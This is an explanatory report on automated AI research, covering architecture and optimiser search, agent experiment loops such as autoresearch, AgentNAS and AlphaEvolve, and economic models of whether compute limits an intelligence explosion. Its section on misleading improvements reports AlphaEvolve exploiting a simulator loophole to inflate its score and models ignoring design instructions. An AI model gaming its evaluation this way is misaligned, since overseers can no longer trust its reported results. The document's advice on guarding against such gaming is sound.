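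Puzzle turned Meta's Llama model with 70 billion weights into models of about 50 billion weights that generate text 2.17 times as fast and keep 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. Retraining used at most 45 billion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for training the original. Nvidia released the models publicly.

*Jet-Nemotron* (2025), also from Nvidia, focuses on attention, which takes a lot of computation when the input is long. The search freezes most of a trained model's weights outside attention, finds which layers need full attention, and gives the rest a kind that takes less computation. The resulting model of 2 billion weights matched or beat well-known open models of similar size, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, and generated text up to 53.6 times as fast, with the peak on very long inputs. People designed part of the replacement, a new attention block, by hand.

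These are large reductions in the cost of running a model, and Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper models let more AI researchers run on the same chips. But neither search made the best available model more capable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish little about the structure of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell whether search helped design them.

### Searching for the training rule

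Programs have also searched for better training rules, which can reduce the compute needed for every later training run. The usual rule for large models is Adam or its variant AdamW. Both set the step for each weight using running averages of the weight's gradient and squared gradient.

Google's *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes a search for a replacement. The search treated the rule as a short computer program, began with AdamW, and used evolution to change lines of code, testing each version by training small networks. It took about 3,000 days of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Once the team had removed the redundant lines, what remained was a very simple rule called Lion. With g as the current gradient and m as a running average, Lion computes

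direction = sign(0.9m + 0.1g), new m = 0.99m + 0.01g,

and moves the weight one fixed step against that direction. Suppose m is 0.5 and g is −2. The sum is 0.45 − 0.2 = 0.25, which is positive, so the weight goes down, and it would go down by the same amount if the sum were 25. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, so it also saves memory.

Lion cut the compute for training some image models by up to a factor of five. It was about as good as Adam or slightly better on language models. Google adopted it for the system that predicts which search advertisements people will click, but it has not replaced Adam in general use. Woehrle and colleagues, for instance, still trained their standard models with AdamW in late 2026.

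A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network, which receives the gradients and outputs the change to each weight. The largest attempt, *VeLO* (2022), also from Google, used about 4,000 TPU-months, roughly 40 times as much chip time as the search for Lion. Its developers reported that it needed no tuning and trained networks more than four times as fast as tuned Adam on half of their 83 test tasks. But an independent evaluation, *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), found that on a standard set of benchmark tasks, VeLO did need tuning for each problem, was no faster than its competitors at reducing the training loss, and did not reliably find better solutions.

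Automated discovery has succeeded more clearly in reinforcement learning. In *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Nature, 2025), a Google DeepMind team trained a network to act as a learning rule by producing the targets that game-playing agents learn from. The team trained many agents with the current rule, then used gradients computed back through their learning to change the rule so that agents would score higher. The finished rule beat every existing rule, including the one used in DeepMind's MuZero, on a standard set of 57 Atari games. It also beat several leading human-designed rules on games not used in the search.

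The search needed about 600 million steps of play per game, which the team equates to three ordinary experiments on the full set of games. Human researchers usually run many more experiments than that when they develop a rule by hand, so this is one of the few cases where automated design seems to have used less computation as well as produced better results. Performance also improved when the search included a wider variety of games. But the tests took place in games and simulated worlds, where an agent can easily play millions of rounds and the score is always clear. They did not include training a language model.

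## Language-model agents that design and train networks

The searches described so far chose among designs that people had defined by listing the parts or writing a grammar. A language-model agent can edit a network's code directly, changing the structure, training rule and settings together, and can borrow ideas from published research. Such agents have found savings in training code, including some that people had missed. But most of their improvements adapt known ideas, and some of the largest gains shrink when researchers repeat the run or use a bigger model.

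### The experiment loop

Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) is a small example of the loop behind most of these systems. A person writes instructions in a text file and gives an agent one file of code that trains a small language model. The agent then repeats five steps:

1. Propose a change, such as an extra layer or a higher learning rate, and write it into the code.
2. Train the model for five minutes on one graphics chip.
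3. Measure how well the model predicts text kept out of its training data.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise restore the earlier code.
5. Record the result and start again.

This allows about 12 experiments an hour, or about 100 overnight. The agent is not allowed to edit the separate file that prepares the data and computes the score.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of binary digits needed to encode each byte of text (about one English letter) using the model's predictions. Lower is better. Suppose one model splits a 1,000-byte text into 250 tokens and needs 3 bits for each, while another splits it into 200 longer tokens and needs 3.6 bits for each. The second model needs more bits per token but fewer for the whole text, 720 instead of 750, so it has the better score, 0.72 against 0.75.

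Every experiment trains for the same five minutes, so a bigger network is better only if its advantages outweigh the fewer training steps it completes. The drawback is that results depend on the chip, because a faster one fits more training into five minutes and may favour a different design.

In March 2026 Karpathy left an agent running for two days. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that it ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together they cut the training time of a larger model by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80 according to the blogger adlrocha in *Auto-research*. One change applied regularisation, which discourages large weights, to a group of weights Karpathy had overlooked.

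The larger model comes from Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), a project that publicly tracks the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on eight chips. In the five weeks before the agent's run, Karpathy and another contributor had cut that time from 3.04 hours to 2.02. Most of the reduction came from changing the training dataset, which cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. The agent could not have made this change because the data were outside the file it was allowed to edit.

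Some critics told Karpathy that autoresearch was a rediscovery of AutoML, the automated tuning, including architecture search, that companies have used for years. He replied that the old architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", because a language model can write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

### AgentNAS: model proposals followed by conventional search

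AgentNAS (Jeong et al., July 2026) offers a way to test Karpathy's reply, because it uses a language model and conventional search one after the other and measures what each adds.

In the first phase, a planning agent examines the data and proposes up to eight networks at a time, with training settings for each, and another agent writes the code. To save time, each network trains for only 30% of its planned length, and the planner sees the scores before it proposes more. The phase ends after at most 160 evaluations. The program then trains the eight best networks fully and keeps the one that does best on validation data, which are examples held back for choosing between designs. The rest of the process starts from this network.

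The second phase turns the starting design into a search space. The language model keeps the network's overall plan but marks up to 20 places where a part can be swapped and writes up to eight alternatives for each. That allows as many as 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, combinations. When Jeong and colleagues made every operation swappable, the number reached about 10⁹⁰, far too many to search well.

The third phase uses regularised evolution, the conventional method that discards the oldest network in a population, to try up to 160 combinations. The program again trains the best eight fully and uses validation data to pick one.

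Jeong and colleagues ran AgentNAS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 varied tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. The starting design alone, without conventional search, did so on 10. The search helped most on images projected onto a sphere, where it lowered the error from 45.08% to 38.71%.

These results come from a single run per task. Jeong and colleagues also repeated the whole process with ten random seeds on six of the tasks, and the average gains were smaller:

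| Task | Average error, starting design | Average error after conventional search |
|---|---|---|
| Images on a sphere | 47.42% | 45.21% |
| Tiled photographs | 10.34% | 9.09% |
| Outcomes of chess games | 36.59% | 34.59% |
| Hand gestures | 8.10% | 8.21% |
| Language identification | 1.64% | 2.10% |
| Fluid flow | 0.57% | 0.66% |

The improvement on the sphere task averaged 2.2 percentage points, about a third of the 6.4 points in the single run, which was one of the best of the ten. The gains on the first three tasks were statistically significant. On the other three, the average error rose slightly.

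Conventional search was still useful. Jeong and colleagues gave three language models up to 480 evaluations and found that they reached a good design quickly, then stopped improving. In several cases, using the next 160 evaluations for conventional search produced a better network than asking the model for more designs. Jeong and colleagues suggest that each new proposal is nearly a fresh guess, whereas conventional search systematically recombines parts. Karpathy's description of conventional search as "totally useless" is therefore too strong, at least for these small networks.

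The choice of conventional search method mattered little. Random search and evolution each did best on three of the six tasks, which fits the earlier finding that results depend largely on how well the search space is built. Here, a language model built the space. On the tiled photographs, random search reached an error of 11.28% after 160 attempts in the model's space, compared with 69.10% after 1,000 attempts in einspace, the grammar-based space that people had written. Building a good space was harder than proposing a good network. Qwen3.6, a smaller open model, produced strong starting designs but wrote some defective alternatives, and conventional search then made its designs worse on five of the six tasks.

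### AlphaEvolve and ASI-Arch

Autoresearch keeps one current best version, while AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes several of AlphaEvolve's developers, describes how AlphaEvolve works. A person supplies the task, a starting program and an evaluator that scores programs. AlphaEvolve puts earlier programs from the database into a prompt, asks language models for new versions, runs them and stores the results. It selects for variety as well as high scores, so an unusual program with a slightly lower score can still become the basis for later ones.

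Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve had made a matrix multiplication used in training the company's Gemini models 23% faster. This cut Gemini's training time by 1%, so the operation must have taken up roughly 5% of that time. AlphaEvolve also found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. These are small percentages of very large systems. Because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, Gemini also helped speed up the training of its own successors.

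Gupta and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on chip design. A processor's cache is a small, fast memory that has to discard data to make room for more, and a fixed rule determines which data it discards. In two days the system designed a rule that improved processor speed by 5.3% over the best earlier rule on recordings of Google's own workloads. On an older, heavily studied benchmark, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. The researchers estimate that people had needed three to five times as long to develop the previous best rules.

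ASI-Arch applied a similar loop to the structure of language models. *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, the July 2025 paper that announced it, reported 1,773 experiments that took 20,000 GPU-hours and produced 106 linear-attention designs that beat the known ones. Linear attention needs less computation than a transformer's usual attention on long texts.

The paper's title, which compares ASI-Arch to AlphaGo, attracted criticism. AlphaGo had beaten one of the world's best Go players, while ASI-Arch's networks were tiny compared with working language models and outperformed their rivals by small margins. Part of each design's score during the search came from a language model's rating of it. With 1,773 candidates, some will score well by luck, so the number of winners is weak evidence that the designs are better until other researchers retrain them at a larger size.

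### Ten weeks with one agent

*Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026) records nearly everything one agent tried over ten weeks, including the failures that most reports leave out. The agent ran about 100 experiments, which used 2,400 GPU-hours. Its task was to design an image classifier with an unusual form of attention, so that it could not simply copy a standard recipe. The agent changed one thing at a time and followed the same keep-or-discard rule as autoresearch.

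On CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose from 69.67% to 96.59%. The agent's first change added a feedforward layer to each attention block, as in ordinary transformers, and provided 21.41 of the 26.92 percentage points gained. The next twelve experiments brought some smaller gains. Of the 29 after that, only six helped, by an average of 0.17 points.

Safdar and Saadeldin then gave the agent access to published papers, allowed it to change more of the code, and told it to base its proposals on earlier research. The share of experiments that changed the code rather than a setting rose from 5% to 76%, and accuracy rose from 95.10% to 96.59%. They made all three changes at once, so the study can't show which one helped.

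The agent got stuck again on ImageNet. Only two of its 18 changes helped, and together they raised accuracy from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent repeatedly called for a fundamentally different kind of operation in its notes, but then proposed another variation on the current design.

Safdar and Saadeldin mostly blame the keep-or-discard rule, which discards any design that is temporarily worse, so the agent can't combine two changes that fail separately but would work together. They suggest developing several designs in parallel, as AlphaEvolve's database allows, and requiring an occasional bold experiment. But they also found that the agent became cautious after a bold idea failed, even when the rules permitted another. People still started each phase and spent an hour or two a day watching for faults.

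### Agents compared with people

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) examined the 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up. Four of the records are credited jointly to a person and an AI agent.

METR classified every record by how original its idea was, and rated none of the four as deep. One of the four raised the lowest learning rate used in training and started training on shorter texts. Station, the agent behind that record, also found that the program had been ignoring one of its settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

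METR estimates that the shallow and moderate ideas in the contest produced a 21-fold speed-up. Speed-ups multiply, so the deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. An agent that never had a deep idea could therefore, in principle, have achieved most of the speed-up.

Four records are too few to show that agents' ideas are shallower than people's, and METR found that these records looked much like recent human entries. Nobody disclosed how much compute the agents used, how many attempts failed or how closely people directed the agents. The models may also have seen the relevant ideas in their training data.

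The 52-fold speed-up of training code mentioned earlier comes from a more controlled test, which Anthropic runs on each new Claude model. The faster code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speed-up of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached 52 times in April 2026. The gain depends on how slow the starting code is, so code that engineers have already optimised is unlikely to speed up 52-fold. But the test stayed the same, so the increase reflects a large improvement in the models.

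Anthropic's other test was an open research problem: can a weaker model reliably supervise a stronger one? The question matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The lower limit, or floor, is how well the weak supervisor does alone. The ceiling is how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method closes:

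share closed = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Anthropic reports that two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between floor and ceiling performance, while a group of Claude agents closed 97%. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the humans' method would reach 64.6% and the agents' method 79.4%. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another.

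The two researchers worked for about a week, or some 80 hours in total if each worked 40, while the agents worked for a combined 800 hours. The agents used about $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour, and at that price a company could easily pay for ten times as many hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, which are harder tasks to hand over to agents. The main weakness is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, where a company would need it.

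### How a reported improvement can mislead

A keep-or-discard loop can report steady progress even if none of its changes does anything. Training involves randomness, so the same code gives slightly different scores each time. Suppose an agent makes only useless changes, tests each one once, and keeps any that beats the best score so far. The first change has a one-in-two chance of beating the original score. The second has a one-in-three chance of beating both earlier scores, and so on. After 100 useless changes, the expected number kept is

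1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the best score will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, even though the network has not improved. An agent that tried 700 useless changes would keep about six by luck. Karpathy's agent found 20, and those changes together also sped up a larger model, so luck is a poor explanation for the result as a whole.

Safdar and Saadeldin's experiments are more exposed to this problem. Of the 23 changes their agent kept on CIFAR-10, 11 raised accuracy by less than 0.13 points, which was the average effect of a new random seed in one of the architecture-search studies described earlier. The agent kept one change because it added 0.01 points, equivalent to one more correctly classified photograph in CIFAR-10's standard test set of 10,000.

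An agent can also fit the validation data used to compare designs without getting better at the task. In a test of AgentNAS on language identification, the first phase lowered the validation error from 9.98% to 5.98%, but the error on separate test data rose from 0.32% for the model's first design to 0.85% for the one it finally chose.

This risk is greater when the goal is to beat a published score. In *AutoSOTA*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) report that their agents improved on the methods of 105 AI papers by nearly 10% on average, taking about five hours per paper. One agent is meant to block invalid shortcuts, such as letting test data leak into training. But the agents still have the advantage of making many attempts at the same target, so the improved methods would need a further test on data not used in the search.

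A weak starting point makes almost any search look good. The 21-point gain from adding a feedforward layer reflects the weakness of the original network more than the agent's skill. Kahn reports that Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, left autoresearch running overnight on company data and got a 19% improvement from 37 experiments. That could be impressive, or it could mean that nobody had tuned the model before.

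A fair comparison should also include the same system without the language model. Loo and Braga-Neto (2026), in *An Agentic AI Scientific Community for Automated Neural Operator Discovery*, simulated a community of laboratories that design networks for predicting the solutions of physical equations. Language models proposed and reviewed the designs in one version, while simple rules did both in the other with the same training budget. The two versions' accuracy was statistically indistinguishable on all five problems, but runs with language models took two to four times as long. Compared with the rule-based designs, the language models' designs needed fewer than half as many weights on one fluid problem but averaged more weights on three of the five problems. The language model was small, with 12 billion weights, so a stronger one might have made more difference.

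Agents also exploit flaws in how people measure their success. While designing cache rules, AlphaEvolve found a loophole in the chip simulator and used it to raise its score. Gupta and colleagues note that the simulator's developers had expected its users to be people acting in good faith. The language models also sometimes ignored instructions about which designs were realistic, so the team checked the final designs by hand.

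Finally, a real gain on a small model can disappear on a large one. Safdar and Saadeldin's agent raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 0.68 points when it switched off two methods of blending training images. With a larger network on CIFAR-100, it gained 0.77 points by switching one of them back on in a mild form. Similarly, Gupta and colleagues found that some cache rules that did well over 100 million processor instructions did not do well over longer runs, so they retested promising rules over a billion.

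Other gains do carry over to large models. Muon, a training rule that a person invented for the NanoGPT speedrun, is now used to train models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Karpathy's nanochat accepts only changes that work at every network depth, which is meant to select for this kind of improvement.

Each of these problems has practical checks:

| Problem | Checks |
|---|---|
| Lucky random seeds | Retrain the old and new versions several times with new seeds. Compare the gain with the usual variation. Report how many changes the agent tried. |
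| Tuning to the test set | Use validation data to choose the design, and the test data only once, at the end. Repeat the test on newly collected data. |
| Weak baselines | Spend as much compute tuning the old version. Run random search, and the same system without a language model. |
| Gaming the metric | Keep the scoring code where the agent can't edit it. Read the winning code. Score it again with a separately written program. |
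| Gains that vanish at scale | Test several model sizes and training lengths. See whether the gain grows or shrinks. Retune the settings at each size. |

The checks can cost more than the discovery. Suppose retraining a network shifts its accuracy by a standard deviation of 0.13 points, and a new change seems to add 0.1. For the gain to be about twice its own margin of uncertainty, researchers have to train each version 14 times, because

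2 × 0.13 × √(2/14) ≈ 0.1.

For autoresearch, those 28 runs would take two hours and 20 minutes on one chip. A company can't repeat a three-month training run 28 times, so it has to judge most changes by how they perform on smaller models.

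## Whether ideas or computing power limit AI progress

Suppose better software let an AI company run ten times as many AI researchers on the chips it already has. The company could design and code far more experiments, but it would have no extra compute to run them. Current estimates of how much this would speed up its progress range from hardly at all to nearly fivefold.

### The work people still do

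Under Amdahl's law, the work that AI doesn't speed up limits how much faster the whole project can go. If AI makes 90% of the work ten times as fast and the rest no faster, the project runs 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10) = 5.3 times as fast. Even if AI did its 90% instantly, the speed-up would be only tenfold.

This ceiling assumes that every project needs the two kinds of work in fixed proportions. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, lets one kind partly replace the other. A team short of people to pick the five best ideas could, for example, have agents test fifty. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input replaces another. At zero, neither can replace the other at all. If people still do a share h of the tasks and AI labour is unlimited, the ceiling is

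(1/h)^(1/(1 − σ)).

With h = 0.1 and σ = 0, this gives the same ceiling of 10. With σ = 0.61, Tadepalli's main assumption, the ceiling is about 370. The value 0.61 comes from an economic model of automation, and nobody has measured the elasticity between AI research tasks.

The ceiling also rises as AI takes over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI do about 60% of the work that still needed people, based on the lengths of 96 tasks that METR uses to measure time horizons. One doubling would cut a human share of 10% to 4% and raise the ceiling with fixed proportions from 10 to 25. The estimate assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research, but people may still choose research directions even when models can handle much longer programming tasks.

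### Adding compute as a second input

Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here Y is the pace of progress, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and all three start at 1. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes √(K × L), so ten times the labour gives 3.2 times the progress. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1, and ten times the labour gives 1/(0.5 + 0.05) = 1.8 times the progress. More labour can then never do more than double the pace:

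| Elasticity σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | None |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | None |

The elasticity makes only a modest difference at first, but a very large one if AI labour grows a thousandfold. Equal weights may also overstate labour's contribution. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute makes up about two-thirds of AI companies' research spending. With that weight on compute and an elasticity of 1, ten times the labour multiplies the pace of progress by only 10^(1/3), or about 2.2.

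### Two answers from the same data

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity from what AI companies buy. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have used far more compute per researcher as a result. When the relative price of compute halves, compute per researcher quadruples if the elasticity is 2, but rises by only 41% if it is 0.5.

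Whitfill and Wu used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek. Compute per researcher had risen so much that they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers can easily substitute for each other.

They then changed one assumption and measured compute by how many frontier-size training runs it could support, rather than by its raw amount, because testing an idea at close to full size takes more compute as models grow. Measured this way, the price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. An elasticity can't be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they can also run extra experiments.

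The data are too weak to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu lacked yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. Because the method relies on changes over time, a wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but both results could be wrong if it drifted. The second result depends more on this assumption, since a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-size experiments never changed.

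Much of the dispute over compute therefore comes down to whether researchers have to test ideas at close to full size.

### When software progress feeds itself

In the calculations so far, the extra labour simply arrives. In a feedback loop, progress in software supplies it, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others have asked whether this can outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a simple version of their condition, S is the level of software and

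growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β).

The exponent λ measures how strongly better software raises research output, and β measures how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Duplicated work lowers λ, but λ can exceed 1 if better software makes each AI researcher more capable as well as cheaper to run.

Suppose β is 1 and the first doubling of S takes six months. If λ is 1.2, each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or 1.15. If λ is 0.7, each doubling multiplies it by 2^(−0.3), or 0.81:

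| λ | First doubling | Second | Third | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 6 months | 5.2 months | 4.5 months | 35 months |
| 0.7 | 6 months | 7.4 months | 9.1 months | 15 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. With λ at 1.2, even an infinite number of doublings would take only about 46 months, which is impossible in practice. At some point λ must fall or β must rise, and the formula doesn't show when. With λ at 0.7, AI still contributes to its own improvement, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

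What matters is whether the ratio λ/β, called the return to research, is above 1. On a steady path, it is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of research input. Tadepalli lists estimates from several fields:

| Field | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
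| Efficiency of running AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Ho and Whitfill produced the second and third estimates and warn against trusting them. They measured research input by counting published papers, which leaves out ideas borrowed from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", which drew heavily on work in computer vision.

They also point out that these estimates ignore the compute limit. If compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, extra labour has only a third of the effect, so the return to research falls from 1.89 to 0.63 for language models and from 1.26 to 0.42 for computer vision. Software progress would then slow unless companies kept adding chips.

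Tadepalli's estimate, in the last row, covers only the first of two conditions. AI has to become cheaper to run quickly enough, and it has to take over new research tasks quickly enough. Tadepalli's central estimate for the second condition is 3.45, well above 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that varied all the uncertain numbers, but Tadepalli says this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The model leaves out compute for experiments, so it covers only whether AI labour could grow fast enough.

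### A threshold for each new model

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, analyze the loop using Epoch AI's *capabilities index*, which puts models on one scale based on their results on many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points to a model's score. They assume a return to research of 1, which means that a 2.7-fold gain in efficiency requires a 2.7-fold rise in research. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, those 6.5 points must raise research output more than 2.7-fold, a threshold of about 15% per point.

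Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think that figure is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points would be only about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). They conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough.

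An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the first eight points had made no difference and the last eight had produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain would be 19% per point (4^(1/8) = 1.19), which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising. But engineers' productivity is only one input to research, so a gain in it should raise total research output by less.

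### How fast software has improved

In Tadepalli's simulations, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than knowing everything else combined. Existing estimates of that rate differ widely. The last column below divides each one by the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year, with both on a logarithmic scale:

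| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Implied return to research |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.09 times | 0.1 |
| Image recognition | 2.5 times | 1.1 |
| Language models, initial training on text | 2.7 times | 1.2 |
| Running a model at a fixed score on science questions | 3.2 times | 1.4 |
| Overall capability of language models, 2025 estimate | 6 times | 2.1 |
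| All language-model software, 2026 estimate | 10 times | 2.7 |

The returns are rough because the staff figure starts in late 2022, while some of the efficiency estimates go back to 2012. Still, the feedback loop either dies out almost immediately or easily sustains itself, depending on the row.

The third row comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which estimated from 231 models that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

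The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). Its method, which underlies Epoch AI's index, puts benchmarks on a common scale and splits the rise in capability between extra training compute and better software. It attributes to software whatever compute can't explain, so an error in the compute figures causes an error in the software figure. Suppose a new model performs as if it had been trained with 20 times the compute of last year's model. If outsiders estimate that it had 5 times as much, they attribute a factor of 4 to software. If it actually had only twice as much, software contributed a factor of 10.

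Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggests that such errors are common. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), he wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have usually been too high, and that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in capability. If other companies' figures are also too high, the higher estimates in the table become more plausible.

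If experiments take most of a company's research compute, as the estimate for OpenAI suggests, even a model with a fairly small final training run can depend on an enormous amount of compute used to find out how to train it. Kaplan still ranks compute as possibly the most important resource in AI research.

These methods count some improvements in data as improvements in algorithms. In nanochat, for example, a new training dataset saved more time than all 20 changes that Karpathy's agent found. Cunningham and colleagues expect filtering ordinary text to give a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about data for later stages of training, because AI systems could help build the practice tasks.

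### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, gives the lowest estimate in the table. They retrained older designs with and without particular improvements, then extrapolated the differences to the largest training runs. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. A factor of about 2,700 came from changes whose benefit grows with scale. The remaining gain was a factor of 2.6 over eleven years, or about 9% a year.

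The two changes that mattered most at large scale were replacing LSTMs (an older design that reads text one word at a time) with transformers, and better balancing model size against the amount of training data. Better algorithms increased efficiency tens of thousands of times for companies with the most compute, but far less for small developers. Gundlach and colleagues warn that algorithmic progress may also slow substantially if compute stops growing.

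Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the danger with two formulas for capability, C, in terms of algorithms, A, and training compute, T. The usual assumption is

C = A × T.

In an extreme version of Gundlach and colleagues' finding,

C = min(A, T) × T.

Suppose A and T both start at 1, and a huge AI workforce raises A to 100. Under the first formula, capability rises from 1 to 100. Under the second, it stays at 1 because the models are too small to benefit from the new algorithms, but it rises to 10 × 10 = 100 if the company then buys ten times the compute.

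Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues looked for improvements whose benefit changes with scale and found their effect negligible. But they used published results, in which newer methods and bigger training runs tended to arrive together, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Gundlach and colleagues' controlled comparisons separate them better, though they depend on extrapolating far beyond the models they trained.

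The past may also be a poor guide to a period of fixed compute. Companies that expected to keep buying chips had good reason to look for methods that work best in huge models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company that expected no more compute would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university researchers already do. Some methods found on small models, such as Muon, also work in very large ones.

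### The case for a compute limit, and the replies

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that computing power limits AI progress. Nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, so they looked at other industries, where labour and capital are often hard to substitute for each other. One study of US manufacturing puts the elasticity at about 0.7. If AI research is similar, they argued, an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would run out after less than a tenfold gain in efficiency.

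Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, turns this into a limit on the speed of progress. With an elasticity of about 0.7 and equal weights, progress could never be more than about six times as fast as today, no matter how many AI researchers there were or how capable they were. That pace would fall as new ideas became harder to find.

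Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide to AI research. Studies of manufacturing usually cover cases where the ratio of workers to machines changed by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of researchers to compute by many factors of ten. The studies also measure the effect of having more workers, whereas AI researchers could become smarter and faster too. In one survey, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would go if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median guess was six times, which is also the supposed maximum speedup from unlimited superintelligent labour.

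Davidson finds any limit below ten implausible because, with the same chips, a brilliant workforce could design better experiments, run them at smaller sizes, stop the hopeless ones early and speed up all the code. This is an informed guess based partly on conversations with researchers, and Davidson accepts that a sceptic could simply maintain that the limit is low.

A more important reply is that compute matters to research mainly through the number of experiments it allows. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Experiments then grow as fast as the number of researchers, so a shortage of compute doesn't develop.

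Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the best models matter, and that a company always wants to make its best models bigger. Davidson replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's total compute over the past decade. The world therefore has enough compute for fewer near-frontier experiments than it did a decade ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed.

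If Gundlach and colleagues are right, that evidence is weaker than it looks, because bigger training runs made existing improvements more valuable each year. Measured progress could then have stayed steady even while researchers found new ideas more slowly. This source of progress would disappear if compute were held fixed. Experiments also take time, and some have to wait for the results of others. Ho and Whitfill note that even infinitely many first-rate researchers couldn't produce unlimited progress in five minutes.

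Davidson thinks an elasticity between about 0.83 and 1 is most likely, in which case the compute limit would hardly matter until AI labour had grown by several factors of ten. But he gives only a 10–40% chance that algorithms alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year.

A shortage of ideas may limit AI research before a shortage of chips does. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which an agent tried to speed up NanoGPT training. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up. The agent's first improvements cost less than that, but its progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending on the agent and its experiments. For an agent like this one, a budget ten times larger would have added very little. The agent's figures come from a single run, and newer models may keep making progress for longer.

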